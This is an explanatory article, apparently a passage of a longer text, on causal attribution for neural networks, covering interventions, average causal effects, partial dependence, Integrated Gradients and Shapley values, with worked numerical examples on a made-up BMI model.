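# Causal attribution for neural networks: defining it by intervention, matching it to expert knowledge, and testing it

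## What does it mean to intervene on a trained network?

Causal attribution explains a neural network by working out how its output would change if one of its inputs or internal units took a different value. A neural network is a function with many weights, which training adjusts on example data until the function predicts some quantity well. Nobody writes down the rule the trained network follows, so people who use one to grade loans or read medical records often want to know which inputs produced a particular prediction. An attribution is a number that measures how much one input contributed.

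Most attribution methods measure something weaker than cause and effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes their results as associations relative to a reference distribution chosen to represent ordinary inputs. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) argued in *Neural Network Attributions* that attribution is a causal question even when the method used isn't causal, because asking what an input contributed to an output amounts to asking what effect it had. They took their definitions from causal inference.

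*Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that predicts a person's body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) from inputs such as miles run per week, daily calorie intake, education, gender and number of dogs owned. An expert would expect running to lower BMI and eating more to raise it. But if the training data cover only fit, very active runners, who eat a lot because they run a lot, high calorie intake will go with low BMI, and the network may well learn that association. It would then predict well for other runners but badly for someone who eats as much and never runs.

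Owning a dog may lower a person's BMI by getting them to walk or run more, but it should make no difference between two people who cover the same distance. A network can still predict different BMIs for two people who are identical except that one owns a dog.

### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) is a list of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the modeller left out. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, traces the idea to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in the 1920s wanted to express mathematically that diseases cause symptoms and not the reverse. An equation such as symptom = β × disease + noise isn't enough, because it can be rearranged to give the disease in terms of the symptom. Wright therefore added a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Leaving out an arrow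 is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any direct influence, whereas an arrow only allows for one.

One plausible SCM for the body-mass example looks like this:

- dogs = noise
- miles = a function of dogs and noise
- calories = a function of miles and noise
- BMI = a function of miles, calories and noise

An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the equations for all other variables unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the gas on high (level 3) and the igniter pressed, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. Suppose somebody instead forces the flame to 1 by some other means. We represent this by replacing the equation for the flame with "flame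 = 1". The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because changing a variable changes its effects, not its causes. Pearl writes this operation as do(X = x), where "do" distinguishes setting X to x from observing that X equals x.

The same encyclopedia entry gives a numerical example that shows how much the two can differ. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20 days out of 100. On deficient days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on her migraines.

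Cheryl gets migraines more often on days when she eats a banana, but eating bananas has no effect on her migraines. She eats one on 18 of the 20 days when she is potassium deficient and on 8 of the other 80. On those 26 days she can expect about 17 migraines, a rate of 0.65, compared with 0.12 on days without a banana. If someone instead gave her a banana every morning, whatever her potassium level, she would still be deficient on 20 days. She could expect 18 migraines on those days and 8 on the rest, a rate of 0.26. The rate would also be 0.26 if someone took the bananas away. Setting whether she eats a banana therefore doesn't change the probability of a migraine, although anyone going by the observed data would tell her to stop eating them.

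The deficiency here is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together. When the confounder is on record, one can often compute the effect of an intervention without performing it, by backdoor adjustment:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_w E[Y | X = x, W = w] · P(W = w)

The back-door adjustment compares cases that share the same value of the confounder W, then averages over W as it occurs in the whole population. For Cheryl this gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Plain observation uses the same two migraine rates and gives 0.65 only because it weights them by how common the deficiency is among banana days (18 in 26). The adjustment is called "back-door" because the path banana ← deficiency → migraine enters the banana through an arrow pointing into it.

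Adjustment works if the variables in W block every such path and none of them is an effect of X. The body-mass model shows why the second condition is needed. Miles is a confounder for the effect of calories on BMI because it affects both, so one should compare people who run equally far. But miles is a mediator for the effect of dogs on BMI, meaning that dogs affect BMI through it. Comparing dog owners with non-owners who run equally far would therefore remove the effect being measured. The effect that remains when the mediator is held fixed is the direct effect, which is zero for dogs. The effect that passes through the mediator is the indirect effect, and the total effect combines the two.

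Adjustment also needs data to compare. If a training set has no non-runners, no adjustment can show how calories affect them. Kancheti and colleagues rule this out by assuming positivity, which means that every value of the input is possible with every combination of the other inputs that occurs.

### The network as a causal model

All of this carries over to a neural network with surprisingly little work. In an ordinary feedforward network each layer is a function of the layer below it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a small network with two hidden layers as its running case, which one can write as

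H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Ŷ = f3(H2)

where X is the input, H1 and H2 are the hidden layers and Ŷ is the output. That is already an SCM. There is no randomness inside, so once the input is fixed everything else follows, and chance comes in only through which input happens to arrive. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, allows one exception, for networks that keep some deliberate randomness such as dropout, which switches off units at random. An intervention replaces one of the equations. A researcher can set a hidden unit to zero, or paste in the value it had on a different input, and let the rest of the network compute as usual.

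If we care only about a network's inputs and output, we can eliminate its hidden layers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that we can always do this by substituting each layer's equation into the next until the output Ŷ is a function of the inputs alone. For example, suppose a made-up network predicts BMI from tens of miles per week (m), thousands of calories per day (c), and number of dogs (d).

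- h1 = max(0, c − m)
- h2 = max(0, m + d − 1)
- Ŷ = 20 + 4·h1 − h2

Substitution gives Ŷ = 20 + 4·max(0, c − m) − max(0, m + d − 1). For a person with m = 1, c = 2.5 and no dogs, Ŷ is 26. Under do(d = 1), Ŷ falls to 25, although this person runs as far as before. So dogs have a direct effect on this network's output that is absent from the SCM for real people. The short formula gives the same answers as the long one for any intervention on the inputs, but it cannot express an intervention on h2. This is a reason to keep the hidden layers when the question concerns the network's internals.

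The inputs have causes of their own, so an SCM needs some assumption about them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that inputs don't cause one another but may share hidden common causes. In their example, neighbouring pixels vary together because they depict the same object, but painting over one patch of an image doesn't change the pixels beside it. The assumption fails for recurrent networks that feed each output back in as the next input, and for a lot of tabular data. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, put an explicit SCM of the inputs in front of the network. In their loan example, high expenses without a high income can cause negative cash flow, and a network computes the risk of default from high expenses, negative cash flow and three other inputs. An intervention on expenses can then change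 the cash flow before the network computes anything. This approach requires someone to supply the SCM of the inputs, which Strobel and colleagues take as given.

Intervening on the inputs requires much less knowledge. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed to the algorithm. The two normally coincide, but anyone can enter a different number, and the algorithm will compute an output from it regardless of the causal relations among the true features.

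Hidden confounders are also harmless here because Ŷ depends directly only on the inputs, all of which are recorded. Miles and calories may well vary together for reasons nobody recorded, so seeing a high calorie intake and setting one can give different average outputs. Kancheti and colleagues' claim that unconfoundedness always holds between an input and Ŷ therefore sounds too strong. But any path from such a hidden cause to Ŷ has to pass through another input, so adjusting for the other inputs always works. In practice, this means fixing one input, letting the others vary as they normally do, and averaging the outputs. The average causal effect is that average minus a baseline.

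### The output and the outcome

We write Y for the outcome, the real quantity that the network is supposed to predict, and Ŷ for the output, the number that the network returns. Notation is not consistent across papers, and Janzing and colleagues use Y for the output, as they say in a footnote. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) says that the distinction between a model's causal structure and the causal structure of the thing it models is crucial but easy to overlook.

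What changes Ŷ is a question that anyone with access to the network can settle by running it. What changes Y is not, and the reason has nothing to do with the quality of the network. Imagine two worlds in which X and Y, both on a standard scale and normally distributed, have a correlation of 0.5. In one world X causes Y, and raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.5. In the other X does nothing to Y, and a hidden common cause produces the whole correlation. Pearl gives the general formula for the linear case:

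Cov(X, Y) = β + Cov(U_Y, U_X)

Here β is the effect of X on Y, and the last term is the covariance between the background factors that affect X and those that affect Y. The data determine the sum of these two terms but not their separate values. Since the two worlds produce the same data, a network trained in either learns the same function, roughly Ŷ = 0.5X. Raising its input by one unit raises Ŷ by 0.5 in both worlds, so probing the network can't show which world it came from. Finding out requires an experiment on X itself or causal assumptions that don't come from the data.

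Some of the apparent disagreement in this literature arises because authors have different outcomes in mind, either the model's prediction Ŷ or the real-world outcome Y. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) holds that the effect of changing a model's input is association-based and doesn't in general indicate causality in real life. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call much the same kind of quantity a causal effect. Both are right, because the effect is causal for Ŷ but, without further assumptions, only evidence of an association for Y.

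The gap is widest for inputs that don't cause Y at all. An ordinary network has connections from every input, so its causal graph has an arrow from every input to Ŷ, even from inputs that don't cause Y. An arrow means only that the input may affect Ŷ. If training drove all the weights from an input to exactly zero, that input would drop out of the equation, but ordinary training isn't designed to do this. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that standard models exploit associations of any kind, so they may use effects of Y as readily as its causes.

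Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, work through five small causal patterns, comparing how heavily a predictor leans on a variable with whether manipulating the variable would change Y. Their predictor is built from decision trees, but a neural network trained for accuracy has the same incentives. Transposed to the body-mass example, the patterns look like this:

| Variable | Its place in the causal graph | Important to the predictor? | Would changing it change BMI? |
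|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie intake | direct cause of BMI | yes | yes |
| Miles run | mediator between dogs and BMI | yes | yes |
| Dogs owned | cause of BMI only through miles | hardly | yes |
| Pairs of running shoes | shares a cause (miles) with BMI | hardly | no |
| Trouser size | effect of BMI | yes | no |
| Referral to a dietitian | effect of both calorie intake and BMI | yes | no |

The entries for dogs and shoes depend on miles being among the inputs. If miles were removed, both would become useful stand-ins for it. Trouser size is probably the best predictor in the table, but buying smaller trousers does not make a person thinner.

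Some questions need both causal models. Karimi sorts requests for explanation by their target, and one example is an applicant who asks how to change a loan rejection. The applicant wants a different Ŷ, so the answer depends on the network. But they have to cut their expenses or find a guarantor rather than type new numbers into the bank's form, and how those actions affect the other inputs depends on how the world works.

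Since we can't determine the true effect on Y from the data, any knowledge of it has to come from elsewhere. Kancheti and colleagues use the term "domain prior" for a property of an input's true causal effect on Y that an expert supplies. Experts rarely know the whole curve relating calories to BMI, but they may know that it rises, that the curve for running falls, or that the direct effect of dogs is zero. A prior can also specify other shapes, such as a U. The learned causal effect is the trained network's average Ŷ under do(X = x). Ideally, the learned and true effects would be equal at every x, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee even that they slope the same way. In the network trained only on runners, the effect of calories slopes down where the expert's prior slopes up.

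## How is the average causal effect of an input defined and computed?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues build the average causal effect (ACE), an average output minus a baseline, from a simpler quantity, the individual causal effect, which concerns one case at a time. Take one person's record, change a single input to the value α, and see how far the output moves:

individual effect = f(record with xᵢ = α) − f(record)

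Here f is the function the network computes. If α is very close to the input's actual value, dividing the individual effect by the change in the input gives the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that input. Methods based on gradients or small perturbations therefore measure individual effects. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that such an effect depends on the particular values of the other inputs.

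The made-up network from the previous section behaves this way. It predicts BMI as Ŷ = 20 + 4·max(0, c − m) − max(0, m + d − 1), where c is thousands of calories per day, m is tens of miles per week and d is the number of dogs. Suppose the dataset has four people. The table shows the network's output for each person under three interventions on calorie intake.

| Miles (m) | Dogs (d) | Ŷ under do(c = 1) | Ŷ under do(c = 2) | Ŷ under do(c = 3) |
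|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| 1 | 1 | 19 | 23 | 27 |
| 2 | 0 | 19 | 19 | 23 |
| Average | | 20.5 | 23.5 | 27.5 |

Going from 1,000 to 2,000 calories raises the output by 4 for the first three people and doesn't change it for the last, who runs 20 miles a week. The bottom row shows the interventional expectations, written E[Ŷ | do(c = α)]. These can differ a lot from the observed averages. If the only person in the data who actually eats 3,000 calories is the one who runs 20 miles, the observed average output at that intake is 23, while the interventional expectation is 27.5.

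### The baseline

For an input that can only be 0 or 1, the usual definition of the ACE is E[Ŷ | do(x = 1)] − E[Ŷ | do(x = 0)]. Calorie intake has no natural pair of values to compare. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore take the interventional expectation at a given value and subtract a baseline, which is the average of that expectation over the input's whole range, with all values equally likely. With a range of 1,000 to 3,000 calories, the baseline in the example is 23.75, so the ACE is −3.25 at 1,000 calories, −0.25 at 2,000 and +3.75 at 3,000.

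Ideally, the baseline would be a point on the network's decision boundary, where its prediction is neutral. But earlier work by Kindermans and colleagues had shown that shifting or rescaling the inputs can change attributions measured from a fixed baseline, such as all zeros. A baseline averaged uniformly over an input's values moves with the inputs. It also gives an ACE of zero to any input whose interventional expectation is the same at every value. A user who knows which interventions are likely can replace the uniform distribution with a better one, or choose a meaningful value as the baseline.

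An ACE is sensitive to the input's range, because the range affects the baseline. If a typing error in one record extends the range to 10,000 calories, the baseline for the same four people rises to about 37.6. The ACE of eating 3,000 calories then goes from +3.75 to about −10, even though the network hasn't changed. The difference between 1,000 and 3,000 calories is still 7 points, because subtracting one ACE of an input from another cancels the baseline. The shape of an ACE curve is therefore more trustworthy than its sign at a particular point.

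### The same curve under an older name

Statisticians had been drawing this curve since 2001, when Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot. To make one, fix an input at α in every record, leave the other inputs as they are, average the outputs, and repeat for many values of α. If inputs don't cause one another, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume, setting one leaves the others unchanged. The interventional expectation is then exactly the partial dependence function, and the ACE is the same curve shifted by a constant. (If inputs do cause one another, partial dependence shows only the direct effect, as Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, prove.)

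Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that Friedman's formula is the same as Pearl's back-door adjustment with all the other inputs as the adjustment set. The curve describes the real outcome Y as well as Ŷ only under further assumptions about the world.

Known properties of partial dependence carry over to the ACE. If the network's function is the sum of a part that depends only on xᵢ and a part that depends only on the other inputs, the ACE curve recovers the first part up to an additive constant. If the function is the product of two such parts, the curve recovers the first up to a constant factor. Networks rarely have either form, and averaging causes problems for functions that don't.

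### Explaining a single prediction

Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate the case for averaging with the function f = ab. They compare the ACE with Integrated Gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed to repair a fault in plain gradients. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so a gradient method gives x no credit, even though the output is 1 and would have been 0 at x = 0. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the whole journey from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

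IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

The attributions then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, computing the average takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

For f = ab, the gradient with respect to a is b. Take a baseline of (2, 2) and an input of (3, 5). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, b averages 3.5, so the attribution to a is 1 × 3.5 = 3.5. Likewise, a averages 2.5, so the attribution to b is 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. The two add up to the change in f, 15 − 4 = 11. For the input (3, 100), b averages 51 along the line, so the attribution to a rises to 51, and the attribution to b is 245.

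Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading because a's attribution jumps from 3.5 to 51 even though its value (3) and its baseline are the same in both inputs. The ACE of a = 3 doesn't depend on the value of b in a particular input. If a ranges from 0 to 10 and b is independent of a with a mean of 5 (mostly small values, with an occasional 100), the interventional expectation at a = 3 is 3 × 5 = 15 and the baseline is 5 × 5 = 25, so the ACE is −10 for both inputs.

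Whether that is a gain depends on which comparison one wants to explain. Between the inputs (3, 5) and (3, 100), the output rises by 285, and the increase is due entirely to b, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues say. But Integrated Gradients compares each input with (2, 2), and in that comparison the effect of a depends on b. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100. The ACE ignores this dependence, so it can be wrong about an individual case. Having a = 3 instead of the average 5 lowers the output by 10 when b = 5, which matches the ACE, but by 200 when b = 100. An ACE of −10 is a reasonable summary of how the network treats a in general, but it understates the effect at (3, 100) by a factor of twenty.

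Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a more practical version of the objection in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. In their example, a model predicts the risk of a heart attack from BMI and hours of sleep. On average, each extra unit of BMI adds 1 percentage point and each lost hour of sleep adds 2. By these averages, someone with a BMI of 30 who sleeps 5 hours should have a risk 9 points higher than someone with a BMI of 25 who sleeps 7 hours. But the model might predict a risk 11 points higher, because poor sleep and high weight reinforce each other. A local attribution method has to divide the full 11 points between the two inputs, and might assign 6.5 to BMI and 4.5 to sleep, but average effects give no rule for doing so. Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, since they want to measure the strength of each input's effect and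 never meant the effects to add up to the total change in the prediction.

As a middle ground between a single case and the whole population, we can average the effect over only the cases that resemble the one in question. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses such an average, called a conditional average treatment effect, as its standard for judging local explanations. It is the average effect of changing one input, given the values of the inputs that no other input causes.

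### When effects cancel

Averaging can also give an input an ACE of zero even though it affects the output. Exclusive-or is the function of two bits that returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both bits are fair coin flips, setting the first to 0 makes the output equal to the second bit, and setting it to 1 makes the output the opposite of the second bit. The output averages 0.5 in both cases. The baseline is also 0.5, so the ACE of either bit is zero at both values, although flipping either bit always flips the output.

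Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019) claim that the ACE satisfies the sensitivity axiom. In Sundararajan and colleagues' version of the axiom, a feature must receive a nonzero attribution if two inputs differ only in that feature and get different predictions. Under this version, exclusive-or is a counterexample to the claim. An ACE of zero at every value means that the average output doesn't respond to the input. This can happen because the network ignores the input or because it uses the input in opposite ways for different cases.

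The ACE also depends on the population of inputs, so it describes a network together with a particular collection of inputs. If the second bit is 1 nine times out of ten, setting the first bit to 0 gives an average output of 0.9 and setting it to 1 gives 0.1. The same function now has a large ACE for the first bit.

The effects of a real-valued input can cancel in the same way. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) simulates 1,000 cases in which the slope of Y with respect to X₂ is −5 when X₃ is negative and +5 otherwise. A model made of decision trees, fitted to these cases, has a nearly flat partial dependence curve for X₂. The paper therefore plots one curve per case instead of the average, and about half the curves rise as X₂ increases while half fall. It calls these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which have the same abbreviation as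 the individual causal effect. Subtracting a case's actual prediction from its curve gives its individual causal effect at every α.

The same thing happened with data on house prices around Boston. The average age of the homes in a neighbourhood seemed to make little difference to the predicted price, but the individual curves spread apart by up to about 14% of the range of prices. They mostly rose with age where homes had many rooms and fell where they had few. These were also tree models, but the plots need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they would work for any network.

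### Estimating the average

The obvious way to compute an interventional expectation, as in the table of four people, is to run the network on every record with the input set to α and average the outputs. With n training records and 100 values of α, this takes 100·n runs for each input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted a method that needs less computation. They also argue that the plain average would have a high variance in a network with many inputs, but this reason looks weak because the standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the outputs divided by √n, however many inputs there are.

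Their alternative is to approximate the network by a quadratic function around the average record. Let μ be the list of input means, with α in place of the mean of the input being changed. A second-order Taylor expansion around μ, averaged over the data, gives

E[Ŷ | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼₖ · Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

where Hⱼₖ is the second derivative of f with respect to xⱼ and xₖ, evaluated at μ. The first-order terms drop out because deviations from the mean average to zero. The covariances come from the training data, except that every covariance involving the intervened input is set to zero, since an input that someone holds at α no longer varies with anything.

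Suppose f = abc and the intervention sets a to 2. Let b and c have means of 3 and 4 and a covariance of 1.5. Then f(μ) = 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The second derivative with respect to b and c is a = 2, and the pair appears twice in the double sum, so the correction is ½ × 2 × (2 × 1.5) = 3. The estimate is therefore 27, which is exact because f has no terms beyond second order once a is fixed. If a and b had a covariance of 1 in the training data, forgetting to set it to zero would add c × 1 = 4 and give 31, because the calculation would still include a dependence that the intervention removes.

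Computing all the second derivatives is slow when there are many inputs, but the formula needs only their weighted sum. Chattopadhyay and colleagues split the covariance matrix into its eigenvectors, the separate directions in which the data vary, and scale each one to a vector v by the square root of its eigenvalue. The curvature of the network along v is then approximately

[f(μ + εv) + f(μ − εv) − 2f(μ)] / ε²

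for a very small ε, and adding up these curvatures gives the double sum. On a network with four hidden layers trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, this took 0.04 seconds per computation where the exact second-order term took 3.04. The two gave almost identical values.

But the slower method in that comparison is the exact Taylor term, and it is more interesting to compare the shortcut with a plain average. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the shortcut evaluates the network about 1,570 times, in three batches. Averaging the outputs over 1,570 randomly chosen training images would take about as many evaluations, with a standard error of about a fortieth of the outputs' standard deviation and no error from the quadratic approximation.

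To avoid repeating the calculation for every α, Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate the interventional expectation at evenly spaced values and fit a polynomial, which they call a causal regressor, to the results. They choose its degree by Bayesian model selection and integrate it over the input's range to get the baseline. Finding the ACE at a new value then only requires evaluating the polynomial. The fit also gives a variance, and they recommend computing more points where it is high. However, this variance measures how well the polynomial matches the estimates, so it will be low even if all the estimates are wrong in the same smooth way.

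### Where the estimate fails

The derivation assumes smooth activation functions, but many networks use the ReLU, max(0, z), which consists of two straight pieces joined at a kink. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, as *SmoothHess* (2023) points out. The correction term then vanishes, and the estimate reduces to f(μ), the output for a single average record.

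Consider a network that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), where x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Set x₁ to 0.5. The output is 1.5 half the time and 0 the other half, so the true interventional expectation is 0.75. The mean of x₂ is 0, so the Taylor estimate is max(0, 0.5) = 0.5. If x₁ ranges from −1 to 1, the full comparison looks like this:

| x₁ set to | True expectation | Taylor estimate | True ACE | Estimated ACE |
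|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The true curve is straight, and the estimated one is bent. Subtracting the baseline happens to cancel the error at −0.5 and 0.5, but it introduces an error at −1 and 1, where the expectation was correct.

Researchers who need second derivatives for other purposes have had the same problem. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) and *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)), after training and without changing the weights. SoftPlus is a smooth approximation of ReLU that becomes closer as β grows. *SmoothHess* instead smooths the whole network with Gaussian noise.

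Smoothing doesn't obviously fix the ACE estimate, because the result depends on the amount of smoothing. In the example above, where the true value is 0.75, SoftPlus gives 1.09 for β = 1, 0.69 for β = 5 and 0.53 for β = 10. A small β smooths so heavily that the estimate describes a different function, while a large β moves the estimate back towards 0.5. Averaging over real records needs no derivatives and avoids both problems.

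### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. If it doesn't feed its outputs back in as inputs, one can unroll it into a long feedforward network and proceed as before. If it does feed them back, changing an input at one step also changes later inputs, so covariances taken from the training data no longer apply. Chattopadhyay and colleagues then set the input to α in every training sequence, let the network generate what follows, and compute means and covariances from the results before applying the Taylor formula. The computation per input now grows with the number of training sequences, which removes much of the saving. One could instead average the final outputs of the generated sequences with little extra computation.

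To limit computation, the method looks back only to a maximum lag. This is the largest lag at which the absolute determinant of the matrix of derivatives of the present output with respect to the earlier input, averaged over the data, is above zero.

### The 2019 experiments

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried the method on four problems. In the first, they trained a three-layer network on Iris, a data set with four measurements per flower for three species. Short, narrow petals had a positive ACE for setosa, medium ones for versicolor and large ones for virginica. For each species, the ACE curve for petal width was high where a decision tree trained on the same data predicted that species. Sepal width showed the opposite trend in both the data and the network.

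Because this network used ReLUs, the curves show what it predicts for one average flower as a single measurement changes, apart from any curvature added by its output layer. That may be good enough for such simple data. The agreement with the tree shows that the network learned the pattern in the measurements, but it is not evidence about the causes of species. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that no other attribution method can give such a global view, but partial dependence plots also give one.

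The second experiment used artificial sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. The first three numbers were all close to 1 in one class and all close to −1 in the other, and the rest were noise around zero. A small recurrent network learned to tell the classes apart with 98.94% accuracy. For one test sequence the ACE gave the first three numbers 0.48, 0.72 and 0, while Integrated Gradients gave them 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2. The ACE of zero for the third number looks like a mistake, given how the data were made. To check, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced one number at a time with noise in a million test sequences and counted how often the predicted class changed:

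| Number replaced with noise | Changed predictions in a million |
|---|---|
| First | 1,956 |
| Second | 9 |
| Third | 0 |

They concluded that the network never uses the third number and that correlations between the inputs had distorted the Integrated Gradients result. The count supports the ACE on the third number, but correlations in the data can't affect Integrated Gradients once training is over, because it uses only the network's function, the input and the baseline. It also gives exactly zero to any input that the function doesn't depend on, so if the value of 0.2 is right, the third number must affect the output somewhere between the baseline and the input, perhaps where the first two numbers are still too close to zero to determine the output.

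The test could easily miss such an influence because it counted only changes of class, and in ordinary sequences the first two numbers have already determined the class. The plots showed only positive contributions, so a plotted zero could represent a negative ACE. The second number also ranked above the first by ACE, but in the replacement test the first mattered far more.

For the third experiment, they trained a recurrent network on NASA flight recordings to predict how each flight would continue. One flight landed on a slippery runway, where the pilot couldn't brake in time, and the plane accelerated sharply after touchdown. They computed effects on the plane's sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. On this flight, sideways acceleration, forward acceleration, pitch and roll from up to 7 seconds earlier all had strong effects, which they say agrees with the official report.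 A normal flight showed no particular pattern. Integrated Gradients separated the two flights much less clearly. The example is encouraging, but it relies on inspecting plots of two flights, with no independently computed effects for comparison.

The last experiment is the best justified. They trained a generative network on MNIST whose decoder draws a digit from ten binary inputs, one for each digit, and ten continuous inputs for variations in style. The continuous inputs are independent of one another by construction, so it is clear what intervening on one of them means. The ACE of each binary input was positive for the pixels that make up its digit. One continuous input controlled rotation, another controlled size, and the others had no visible effect, which matched the images they saw when they varied these inputs directly. They computed the expectations by direct sampling, so the experiment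 supports the definition of the ACE but doesn't test the Taylor estimate.

### Later versions

Other researchers have since used the name "ACE" for different quantities. *Contrastive ACE* (2021) keeps the definition with its uniform baseline and uses it to train image classifiers that generalize to new kinds of images. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the Taylor estimate but recomputes the means and covariances after each intervention to handle inputs that affect one another. Kancheti and colleagues subtract the expected output at one chosen baseline value of the input, and use "ACE" for both direct and total effects.

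Some versions ignore the sign of the effect. *Speech World Model* (2025) averages the distance between the output probabilities with and without the intervention. In *Neural Networks Decoded*, Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024) measure how far an intervention on the input shifts the outputs of a group of layers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference between probability distributions. They describe their ACE as capturing the direction of an effect, but their formula takes an absolute value, so it can't be negative. Such measures would register exclusive-or, because they compare outputs case by case before averaging, so opposite changes can't cancel. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) studies a network that controls a machine. The intervention adjusts a whole layer, and the ACE is the resulting change in the machine's tracking error, so a negative value is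 an improvement.

*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) measures what an input itself contributes, beyond what it passes on from other inputs, rather than its average effect. The paper relates this contribution to Sobol' indices, which divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. For the exclusive-or of fair bits, the ACE of each bit and the Sobol' index for each bit alone are both zero, but the index that also counts interactions is 1.

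## What should replace the inputs that are left out?

Unlike average effects, the Shapley value gives a rule for dividing a single prediction among the inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players earn together, and researchers later applied it to models by treating the inputs as the players. For a network, the amount divided is the difference between its output for one case and some reference output.

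The made-up BMI network from the earlier sections predicts 23 for someone who runs 20 miles a week and eats 3,000 calories a day. For a reference person who doesn't run and eats 1,000 calories, it predicts 24. (Neither has a dog.) To divide the difference of −1, start with the reference person and switch the inputs one at a time to the values of the person in question. The effect of each switch depends on the order:

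| Order | Change from calories | Change from miles |
|---|---|---|
| Calories first | +8 | −9 |
| Miles first | +4 | −5 |
| Average | +6 | −7 |

The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so calories get a credit of +6 and miles a credit of −7. In general, the credit of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, S runs over all sets of inputs that don't contain i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the probability that a random order reveals exactly the inputs in S before i. There are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, so with more than about 20 inputs most software samples them instead.

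Shapley proved that this is the only formula with all four of these properties, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to v(all inputs) − v(no inputs).
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount to every set get the same credit.
- **Dummy:** an input that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if v is the sum of two functions, each input's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

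*Local Additive Feature Attribution* sketches why these axioms allow only one attribution. If a game has value 1 when everyone in a certain group is present and 0 otherwise, the dummy axiom gives nothing to players outside the group, and symmetry and efficiency split the 1 equally among its members. Every v that is zero when no players are present is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity determines its attributions too.

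But the theorem takes v as given, and a network can't run with some of its inputs missing. In the example, the reference person supplied the missing values. Often there is no obvious reference person, so many methods compare the case with the average output and fill in the missing inputs at random. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, point out that researchers had done this in several ways and got very different results. Each way defines its own v, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which one to use.

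### Two rules for filling in

Write x_S for the known values in the case at hand and X_R for the remaining inputs. The two most common rules are

- marginal expectation: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]
- conditional expectation: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Given a table of records, the marginal rule overwrites the known inputs in every record with x_S, runs the network on all the altered records, and averages the outputs. The conditional rule keeps only the records that already have the values x_S and averages the network's outputs for those. Both rules give the average output when no inputs are known and f(x) when all are.

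If the inputs are independent, the rules also agree when only some inputs are left out. For the exclusive-or of two fair coin flips, both rules give each bit a credit of −1/4 at (1, 1), where the output is 0 and the average is 0.5. Each bit therefore has a nonzero Shapley value here, although its ACE is zero.

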